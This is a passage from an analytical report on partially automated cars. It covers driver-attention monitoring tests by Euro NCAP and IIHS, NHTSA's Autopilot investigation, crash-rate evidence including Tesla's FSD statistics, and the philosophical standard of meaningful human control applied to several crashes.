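Euro NCAP expects a warning after the driver looks away once for three to four seconds, compared with five for the Ford. At the Ford's speed, a car travels 33 to 67 metres in the extra one to two seconds. A driver who does not look back within three seconds of the warning counts as unresponsive, and the car must begin an emergency manoeuvre within five seconds of the start of a further, distinct warning. With the longest permitted times, the car should be taking over about 12 seconds after the driver looked away.

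Euro NCAP also rewards cars that compensate for a distracted driver. Within one second of the driver looking away, the car should make its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver. A car at 80 km/h (50 mph) travels 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds. If braking at 1 g would just have stopped it in time, braking 4.4 metres later means a collision at about 34 km/h. This helps only if the car detects the hazard, and neither Ford braked.

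### What gaze cannot show

In Philadelphia, the software recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, though she was probably using a phone. NTSB investigators tested how the system classified the gaze of a driver of similar height in another 2022 Mach-E. It could not distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in the same line of sight. The NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without receiving an alert.

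A camera facing the driver records the direction of her eyes but not what they are focused on, so the system can count a glance at an object between her and the road as a glance at the road. Carmakers can reduce this error, and Euro NCAP now awards five of its 25 driver-monitoring points for detecting phone use. The NTSB has recommended that Ford's new cars distinguish between these two kinds of glances and warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up.

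Even a perfect eye tracker would not show whether the driver understood what she saw. In the Volvo test-track experiments, some drivers watched the obstacle and waited for the car to brake, and any gaze monitor would have classed them as attentive. A monitor can therefore detect that a driver isn't watching much more reliably than it can confirm that she is ready to intervene.

Alcohol is a similar problem, because a drunk driver can still look straight ahead. Euro NCAP offers two points for detecting impairment not caused by fatigue, but it sets no detailed requirements for the warning and relies largely on the carmaker's account of how the system works.

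### How the systems compare

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine carmakers. IIHS rated eleven poor, two marginal and one, the Teammate system in the Lexus LS, acceptable. None earned a good rating, which requires a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, according to IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

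The ratings combine several groups of tests. Three of them concern attention:

| What IIHS tested | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detect when the driver is not looking at the road or her hands are not ready to steer | No system met every requirement; Ford's two came very close |
| Reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | Lexus Teammate, both Ford systems and GM's Super Cruise met them all |
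| Emergency response | Start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and block the automation for the rest of the drive | Only Super Cruise met them all; three systems did nothing |

When a test driver looked away with her hands full, Teammate began its alerts after four seconds and started slowing the car after 16. Seven other systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds. Mercedes-Benz's system had no camera pointed at the driver.

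Ford's systems did well on both monitoring and reminders, but the Mach-E rated poor overall. The institute also marks systems down for faults unrelated to driver monitoring, such as letting the driver switch off emergency braking while the car steers, which BlueCruise allowed. A buyer who saw only the overall rating might assume that the Ford was bad at monitoring its driver, although it was among the best in these tests.

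As IIHS describes them, its reminder tests measure how soon a car responds after the driver disengages and stays disengaged, so they don't cover a driver who keeps glancing up. Ford's system met all of those requirements, but a similar system gave no alert in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash because the driver kept glancing up. Euro NCAP's test includes repeated short glances, which makes it harder to pass and closer to how people behave when they read a map.

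Testers have not agreed on what counts as good monitoring. According to the NTSB, IIHS and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports both rate partial automation but differ in their assessments of some of the same vehicles. The IIHS results are also two and a half years old, and the institute expected carmakers to improve their systems quickly through software updates.

### The Autopilot investigation

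The largest body of evidence on a weak attention check comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which began in August 2021 after Teslas had hit stopped emergency vehicles. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. According to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*, one purpose of the analysis was to explore whether Autopilot might be "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision".

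By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them by type. It set aside 377, because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was inconclusive. Another 75 involved the test version of Full Self-Driving, and 37 fitted no category. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

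- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.
- In 145, the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road, and usually left its lane almost at once.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on.

News reports often quoted the total. For example, Newsio's *Federal regulator finds Tesla Autopilot has critical safety gap* (2024) said that a safety gap in Autopilot had contributed to at least 467 collisions. That overstates the evidence, because the evidence that drivers had stopped paying attention comes mainly from the 211 frontal crashes. A driver whose car suddenly slides off a wet road may have been paying attention.

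For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

NHTSA stresses that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in more than half of these crashes. At 75 mph, five seconds leaves a driver only about 2.6 seconds to start braking, as calculated earlier, which is close to the average takeover time in experiments. The 19 crashes in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more are much stronger evidence of inattention, and so are the drivers' actions. Among 135 crashes with usable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

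These drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's requirements for showing attention. This is the investigation's most important finding about monitoring, because it means that drivers could pass the check without watching the road. It does not show how common such drivers were among all Autopilot users, since those who were watching and braked in time do not appear among the crashes.

The 111 accidental overrides suggest a different fault. Tesla relied on drivers applying some force to the wheel to show they were there, but a larger force switched off Autopilot's steering, so a driver responding to a reminder could switch it off by accident. NHTSA does not say how many of the overrides began this way. In 43 of the 55 it studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver had overridden Autopilot's steering.

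The agency also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that drivers could use with few restrictions. It based this judgment on the systems' design and the circumstances of crashes, not on crash rates, because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways, which makes the counts hard to compare.

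#### The recall and the second inquiry

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering every model it had equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla concluded that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls might be insufficient for a driver assistance system that needs constant supervision. The remedy was a software update. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024. Its *EA22002 Close Resume* described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

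At the same time, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Its crash analysis does not show whether it did, because all the crashes it counted happened before the recall. The Tesla systems that IIHS rated were also running older software. Both are good evidence of how Tesla checked attention before December 2023, but they provide little evidence of how well it has done so since.

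### Whether alerts change what drivers do

Drivers clearly respond to alerts, but those in the Tesla study learned to do so without paying more attention. IIHS reports that some drivers in its study of Volvo's Pilot Assist used phones or ate while still meeting the system's attention requirements. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this is what paying attention means.

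Gaze alerts should be harder to satisfy without looking at the road. They may explain why drivers in the Munich simulator did not spend more time looking away as their trust rose, but the experiment could not test this because both groups received the alerts. The Tesla and Volvo trials have the same weakness. To measure how much the alerts reduce inattention, researchers would have to compare drivers who receive them with similar drivers who do not. On public roads, that would mean removing a safeguard.

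#### The case against stricter alerts

If five seconds is too long for a driver to look away, a carmaker could set the alert timer to two. A shorter limit catches more distracted drivers, but it also interrupts more drivers who are checking a mirror, looking for an exit or watching a cyclist at the roadside. The usual objection is that drivers would find the car unbearable and turn off some of its features. People who hear many needless alerts may also stop taking the useful ones seriously.

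In the Tesla study, drivers got a reminder about once every three miles, and about half of the reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Some drivers probably found this irritating.

Autocar India lists "fewer intrusive alerts" among the main changes in Euro NCAP's 2026 rules. Euro NCAP's testers drive each car on public roads and note alerts that serve no purpose, and the programme may withhold points if a feature causes serious acceptance problems. For driving-related glances, such as a look in the mirror, it gives points only for a more sensitive response from the car's safety systems, not for a warning. To discourage drivers from switching the monitor off, Euro NCAP requires that it be on at the start of every journey and that a single press of a button not disable it. The driver must also be unable to adjust its sensitivity.

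A car that both warns a distracted driver and adjusts its safety systems is also allowed to stop issuing distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. This seems a reasonable trade-off when the driver is steering by hand, because the car will brake a little earlier if she misses something. It is a worse trade-off under partial automation, because in a silent failure the car has not detected the hazard. More sensitive braking may then achieve nothing, leaving the driver's attention as the only protection.

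Testers expect annoyance to matter, but none of this shows that strict alerts drive many people to switch systems off. Whether they do probably depends on how often the alerts are wrong. Teammate alerts drivers after four seconds and Ford's system after five, which suggests that carmakers think customers will tolerate alerts that come much sooner than the 15 seconds that seven systems exceeded in 2024.

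If a driver annoyed by the alerts can disable the monitor and keep the automation, stricter alerts could leave her less protected than lenient ones. Carmakers can prevent this by making the automation unavailable without the monitor. She might then stop using the automation and drive by hand, which would reduce safety only if partial automation prevents crashes.

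## Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Nobody has convincingly shown that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking already prevents, and nobody has shown that it causes more crashes than it prevents. The independent studies mostly cover older cars, and few had data on when drivers were using the system. Tesla has that data for its own cars, and its published figures favour the system, but other factors could explain them.

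### The right comparison

The ideal test would compare the same drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with and without lane centring. Emergency braking would need to be working in both conditions, because it prevents many crashes by itself. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on motorways than Rogues without them. Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, so anyone who compares them with cars that have neither will attribute the benefit of emergency braking to the automation.

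Partial automation might still add some protection. Drivers using adaptive cruise control leave longer gaps, which should mean fewer emergencies. Lane centring might keep a car from starting to drift, while lane departure prevention corrects a drift that has already begun. But as the Ford crashes showed, partial automation and emergency braking can miss the same hazard.

Road type distorts simpler comparisons the most. In 2021, interstate highways carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had only 10% of the crashes. Per mile, that is about a third of the rate on other roads. Drivers use partial automation mainly on motorways, so even a useless system would appear to work. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million miles elsewhere, and that the system has no effect at all:

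| | Motorway miles | Other miles | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 900,000 | 100,000 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Driving by hand | 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2 |

The system seems to reduce crashes by 45%, but the comparison mixes different types of road. Limiting it to motorways would remove the error this causes but not all the others, because drivers also use these systems less on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

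The ages of the driver and the car also affect the comparison. Young drivers crash more often per mile, and they probably buy fewer new cars with expensive options. Newer cars have more safety features of every kind. Researchers must also count the same kind of crash for cars with and without partial automation, since far more crashes require a tow truck than set off an airbag.

### Insurance claims and police reports

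In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for Nissan Rogues and for BMW and Mini cars with different equipment. It looked at claims for damage that the insured driver did to other people's property, as in a rear-end crash. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer of these claims, and adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation did not reduce them further.

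BMWs with the emergency features had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Lane centring again brought no further reduction. Cicchino later discovered that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar, so the cruise control may not explain the larger reduction.

Insurers' data do not include the type of road or whether the system was on at the time of a crash. IIHS (2024) points out that the many claims for low-speed collisions would make any benefit on motorways look smaller.

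Cicchino, who works at IIHS, examined whether such a benefit was missing from the claims data. She used police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022 and kept only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which a car hit the one in front or drifted out of its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the driver's age and gender, the state and the model year. She repeated the analysis for roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have the system on. If the automation was preventing crashes, the difference should have appeared on motorways and largely disappeared on slow roads.

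The table compares cars with partial automation to cars with only the matching crash-avoidance features. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Crashes per mile with partial automation | Motorways and similar roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower (0% to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20% to 59% lower) |
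| Nissan, lane departure | 25% lower (0% to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7% to 49% lower) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The Nissans with partial automation crashed less, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads, where the lane centring works only behind another vehicle, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because the difference in lane departures on motorways was greatest in the dark. IIHS reports that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages.

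The NTSB summarises the study as finding that partial automation did not result in lower crash rates. The summary is correct about cause, but it omits the lower crash rates that Cicchino found for the Nissans and did not attribute to the system.

Her check on slow roads has a weakness that she partly acknowledges. She knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on each kind of road. If owners with partial automation did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove there less, and their motorway figures would understate any benefit. For this to explain the whole 43% difference, though, the share of their driving done on slow roads would have to be little more than half that of other Rogue owners, which seems unlikely.

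A bigger limitation is that drivers may not use the system their car has. In one trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If drivers use a system for 20% of those miles and it halves crashes while it is on, total crashes fall by only 10%. If it makes crashes 50% more likely, the total rises by 10%. The BMW interval includes both results, so the study could have missed a large effect in either direction.

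Studies of General Motors' Super Cruise have been similarly inconclusive about crashes. In 2022, Leslie and colleagues compared GM cars with and without it on motorways and, according to Cicchino, reported no meaningful difference in crash risk. LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving by hand or with cruise control alone in similar conditions, which suggests a possible benefit. But hard braking is an imperfect measure of danger, because a driver who never notices a stopped car does not brake at all, as happened in both Ford crashes.

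### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla has published safety figures for years. In the third quarter of 2025, it counted one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Autopilot is mainly a motorway system, so this comparison has the same flaw as the invented example above. In 2024, Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Autopilot figures for road type and found the two crash rates closer together than Tesla had reported.

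In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports 715 major collisions in North America, or one per 5.1 million miles, compared with a US average of one per 699,000. Tesla described this as seven times fewer. By 2026 the figures had moved to one per 5.3 million and one per 660,000, according to Electrek. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives figures for Teslas driven by hand, which make a large difference to the result:

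| Compared with | Miles per major collision | FSD's distance (5.3 million miles) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| US average | 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Teslas driven by hand, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 |

Active safety features include emergency braking, so the last row is the fairest of the three comparisons. Most of FSD's apparent advantage disappears when the comparison car is also a Tesla with modern equipment.

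#### The American average

In its own data, Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or a similar restraint deploys. To calculate the American average, it divides the miles driven by all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag.

Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, to redo the comparison using airbag crashes for both groups of vehicles. Tesla had earlier claimed that its cars went ten times further between crashes when using FSD or Autopilot. Benedetti's correction reduced that to about three times. If a similar correction applies to the newer figures, the average American vehicle goes roughly two million miles between airbag crashes, about as far as a modern Tesla driven by hand.

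Benedetti warned that even the figure of three times did not measure FSD's safety, because the comparison had other flaws. Teslas on American roads are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all vehicles. The government's mileage also includes lorries and motorcycles. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Phil Koopman calls Tesla's document "marketing puffery".

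Tesla also claims seven times fewer minor collisions, but it has no independent American figure for minor collisions. It estimates one by multiplying the national average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. Any error in the average for major collisions therefore carries over to the estimate for minor ones.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, but it defends its method on its website. Tesla argues that the tow-away database is the closest match in severity, since about 72% of crashes in the main alternative involved only property damage. It adds that many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes the national average look better than it is. Similar severity is a reason to choose the tow-away database but not to count every crash in it, because, as Reuters found, it records which crashes deployed airbags.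 Tesla's point about unreported crashes is fair, although the police probably hear about most crashes serious enough to need a tow truck.

Critics also object that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. This criticism seems weaker, because most drivers in the takeover experiments responded within five seconds, and a 30-second window includes crashes that happen after the driver has been steering by hand for some time. Five seconds may still miss some crashes, however. In NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, up to 12 of the 55 accidental overrides it studied in detail led to a crash five seconds or more later.

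#### Teslas compared with Teslas

Tesla's main answer is that comparing FSD with its own hand-driven cars is "the most direct and statistically valid comparison". Readers can use Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier prepared for European regulators, to check how much of the difference between the two comes from road type. The table covers major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. Arterials are main through roads, collectors are the busier streets in towns, and local roads are mostly residential.

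| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Across all roads, FSD had 0.20 major collisions per million miles and manual driving had 0.51, so FSD's rate was 61% lower. But if the manual drivers had driven FSD's mix of roads and crashed at their own rate on each, their overall rate would have been

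0.63 × 0.213 + 0.11 × 0.459 + 0.22 × 0.760 + 0.04 × 0.999 ≈ 0.39

FSD's rate of major collisions is 49% lower than that, so road type explains only some of the difference. The comparison is based on 382 collisions in 1.9 billion miles, too many for chance to plausibly explain the remaining gap. Tesla also says it spent several months auditing these data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

The remaining difference could come from how people use the system. Tesla acknowledges it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it describes the results as associations rather than causal estimates. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, more of the difficult miles are counted as manual driving on every kind of road. The people who use FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners. The FSD figures come only from cars with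 Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, and Tesla describes no such limit for the manual group, which probably includes older cars.

Reuters reports that researchers also object that Tesla is comparing two groups of human drivers, one of which has FSD to help. This is a good reason not to use the figures as evidence that the car could drive alone, since every crash that a driver prevented by taking over counts as safe FSD mileage. The objection doesn't apply to judging partial automation, because the aim there is to measure the car and its supervising driver together.

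Tesla's first European results look even better. EVwire (2026) reports that in five countries FSD had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles between 10 April and 26 July 2026, while hand-driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine collisions, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But with so few miles, FSD's true collision rate could still be as high as about two-fifths of the manual rate.

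According to zecar, both groups come from the same countries and dates. It advises caution until someone independent verifies the figures. The period also covers only drivers' first weeks and months with the system, and in the Volvo trials drivers became more distracted as they got used to their system.

### What American crash reports can show

NHTSA's 30-second reporting rule dates from July 2021. It applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a tow truck removes a vehicle, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

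Up to December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each. These counts depend partly on how each carmaker learns of crashes, so they don't show that Teslas crash 70 times as often as Fords. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data that the cars transmitted, while Ford's transmitted data did not include whether an airbag had deployed. Without those automatic notifications, Tesla would still have had about 415 reports, far more than any other maker. The NTSB thinks differences between the systems may explain part of the gap but not all of it.

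A carmaker cannot report a crash it does not know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it. If Ford can be unaware of a crash that killed two people, it has probably missed less serious ones. The NTSB concluded that the database likely does not reflect the full extent of these crashes.

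Even a complete list would not give a crash rate, because carmakers do not have to report how many miles their customers drive with the systems on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require this, but NHTSA never did. The database also leaves out crashes in the same cars when the system was off.

Outsiders also learn little about each crash. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla alone routinely redacts its crash details as confidential business information. The three fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson found in November 2026 were in such redacted filings.

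According to the senators, NHTSA regards the reports as an early warning of possible defects rather than a way to compare manufacturers. The reports can provide that warning because a cluster of similar crashes may reveal a fault regardless of how many miles the cars have driven.

### What the cars record

Investigators often cannot tell from a car's standard crash recorder whether the automation was on. Nearly all new American cars have a recorder, and federal rules specify what it must store, such as the car's speed. In 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add driving automation to the required data.

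Both Ford investigations depended on data that Ford had chosen to record, and in both cases the data had gaps. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had kept the San Antonio car's BlueCruise module from recording the crash, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. The BlueCruise data that the car transmitted stopped five and a half minutes before impact, and the data transmitted by the Philadelphia car covered none of its trip. Investigators also needed Ford's help, and a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system, to retrieve the available data. The NTSB said that without that help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

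The European Union requires data recorders in cars to store the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash, which in effect covers partial automation. The rule has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

### What the figures support

The evidence best supports little or no effect on total crashes from the older systems that require hands on the wheel. A large effect was unlikely, because rear-end and lane-departure crashes on interstates made up only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021. A system that drivers used for half of their interstate miles could prevent at most 3% of crashes, and emergency braking would already prevent some of these. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, has called partial automation a convenience feature rather than a safety enhancement, according to WDBO. That reasonably describes the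 studies' findings, but the studies were not sensitive enough to show that the systems make no difference while they are on.

Tesla's comparison within its own fleet is the best evidence of a benefit for any current system. FSD also works on city streets, so it could affect many more crashes than the Nissan and BMW systems. The difference of about half is large enough to take seriously, but drivers' choices about when to use FSD could explain much of it, and outsiders cannot check this without data on individual trips.

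The evidence of harm comes from field trials and crash investigations rather than from crash rates. Field trials show that drivers become more distracted, and investigators have found drivers who crashed because they relied on the system too much. Neither includes the crashes that the same systems prevented. No crash-rate study described here found a significant increase in crashes, but as the rescue-rate example showed, a car that makes fewer errors may not crash less often.

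A carmaker could learn much more by randomly choosing some willing owners and turning the system off in their cars for a few months. If major collisions were as frequent as they are in manually driven Teslas on highways, reliably detecting a 20% reduction would take about 1.7 billion highway miles in each group. Tesla's customers drove 1.2 billion highway miles with FSD in the first ten months of 2025, so Tesla could probably run such a trial, but a carmaker with few users could not.

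## What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control is a philosophical standard for judging whether people control a machine, such as a partially automated car, well enough to answer for what it does. Crash statistics could show that the car is safe without showing that anybody controls it. A driver using a hands-free system is responsible for the driving, but software is steering, and the engineers who decided what the car would brake for finished their work years earlier. The standard has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to follow the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person both to understand the machine and to recognise their own responsibility for it.

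### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so be morally responsible for them. In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Tesla's Elon Musk and about 1,000 researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but it was not specific enough for engineers to know what to build.

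One answer was to keep a person in the loop, but that could include someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on, and who may lack both the information and the options to make a real decision. Some writers therefore wanted a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Others thought commanders who followed NATO's targeting procedures would keep control even if nobody approved each attack individually.

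Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the first detailed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agree that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that official procedures alone would ensure that commanders understood their weapons. They also propose applying the idea of meaningful human control to cars, where the most important decisions may likewise be made long before the danger arises.

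Their account builds on work by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in 1998 how much control people need over their actions to be morally responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza's answer is "guidance control", which has two requirements.

The first requirement is that the process leading to an action must respond to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, a person with a strong reason to act differently would recognise it and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia does not meet this requirement if he sees that a stranger in the street needs help and accepts that he ought to go, but cannot leave the house.

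Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning she has taken responsibility for it. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she can't blame the coin, because she knew it was random when she chose to rely on it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account from a single mind to people and machines acting together, treating the machine as part of the process through which people act. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

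### The tracking condition

A system meets the tracking condition if it is demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put it. A reason is a consideration for or against doing something, such as the fact that a person is standing in the road. The system's behaviour must vary with the reason, but the car doesn't have to understand it. "System" includes the driver as well as the car, and sometimes the road and the traffic rules. A partially automated car that fails to detect a pedestrian can therefore be part of a system that meets the condition, provided the driver reliably brakes.

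Meaningful human control depends as much on what a system would do in other circumstances as on what it has done so far. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. They illustrate it with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The software gave the right answers by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

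The Ford's cruise control can mislead its driver in much the same way, because it slows behind every moving lorry at 70 mph but may not slow for a stopped one.

No machine responds correctly every time, so the condition needs a threshold for reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this threshold depends on the purpose and the setting, and do not specify one. They also leave open whose reasons count. These may include the reasons of designers, lawmakers or the public as well as the driver's, so a car that would not break a traffic law at its driver's request could still be under meaningful human control.

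Meeting the conditions also does not make a system good. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway in an unlawful attack. If the weapon does what he wanted, it is under meaningful human control, and he is plainly to blame.

### The tracing condition

The tracing condition concerns people. Somewhere among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one person who meets both of these requirements:

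- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them, or react morally in other ways, because of what the system does and their role in it.

The name comes from the way people judge a drunk driver. She may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her earlier choice to drink when she knew she would be driving. With a complicated machine, responsibility may trace back to somebody else. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and may be blameless if one of them failed.

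Van den Hoven argued earlier that operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers should not make that check impossible or unduly difficult. Ford seems to have fallen short of this with the Mach-E, whose manual does not specifically mention the 65 mph cut-off for stopped vehicles.

*Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) discusses a more extreme case from aviation, the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots neither knew about nor understood a new automatic control system on the aircraft, so they could hardly have checked its limits before taking off.

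Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want meaningful human control to ensure that there are always people able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame if it happens.

### Michon's three levels of control

Traffic psychologists already had a way of describing control. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into three levels.

| Level | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Planning the trip | Choosing a destination and a route |
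| Tactical | Choosing manoeuvres | Deciding to overtake a lorry |
| Operational | Moving the car from moment to moment | Turning the wheel, pressing the brake |

These levels describe well how a driver and a car share the work, but they make a weak test of control if responding to the driver at any one level is enough. A driver who only types in a destination would count as in control because the car goes where she wants, even if she had no idea how it sets its speed or what it fails to detect.

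The levels apply equally well to software. In a Level 2 car, the automation has operational control most of the time, but nobody can hold software responsible for a death.

### Three crashes under the two conditions

Calvert, Santoni de Sio and colleagues applied the conditions to the Williston and Tempe crashes described earlier and to a third crash in California. In May 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a parked police car there, and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries. No official report on the California crash had appeared, so they relied on police statements in the press.

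The analysis begins with operational control. None of the three drivers was steering or braking, so the automation had operational control and could pass it to the driver at any moment, whether or not the driver was ready. At this level, no control seems to be missing, because either the car or the driver always has it.

Calvert and colleagues next asked about tracking, which is whether driver and car together had acted on anybody's reasons. A car about to hit a lorry, a pedestrian or a parked police car should brake or swerve, for moral, social and legal reasons. The drivers, the makers and the people in the way presumably all wanted that. None of the cars braked suitably before the impact, so the researchers concluded that tracking had failed.

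For tracing, Calvert and colleagues considered who might qualify. The drivers could be expected to realise that they might be held responsible. But understanding a system means knowing how to use it as well as knowing facts about it, and people are bad at sustained monitoring. Calvert's team therefore doubted that the drivers could properly judge either the car's abilities or their own.

The makers, by contrast, evidently knew their cars' limits, since they had said clearly that the cars could not cope with every situation and needed a watchful driver. But many companies had used such disclaimers to protect themselves from legal and moral consequences.

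| Candidate | Understands the limits of the car and its driver | Recognises own responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Doubtful | Yes |
| Maker | Yes | Only to a limited extent |

The tracing condition requires one person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but in the table they belong to different people. Calvert and colleagues add that the authorities who approve vehicles, which play an important legal role in many European countries, might also be candidates.

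Whether the makers meet the condition depends on how one reads its second part. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word it, a person need only understand that others may legitimately blame them. A company that writes careful disclaimers probably understands this well, and may write them for that reason. The makers fail only if the condition also requires them to accept the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to intend this, since they say that programmers who know a weapon's limits but "do not feel responsible" for its use fail the condition.

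The conclusion about tracking is less secure. If the tracking condition requires a system to respond reliably across many circumstances, one failure to brake cannot show that the system fails it. Calvert and colleagues accept that a crash need not indicate a loss of control, and that people driving by hand might have crashed too. Yet they extend their conclusion to Levels 1 to 3 in general. Three crashes cannot support that generalization, but research on how badly drivers monitor the automation supports it better.

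Ford's cut-off is a clearer example than any single crash because the cruise control will miss a class of hazards by design. Whether the driver and car together fail the condition depends on how often the driver compensates when the system misses a hazard. In the Volvo test-track experiment, 21 of 76 drivers failed to compensate.

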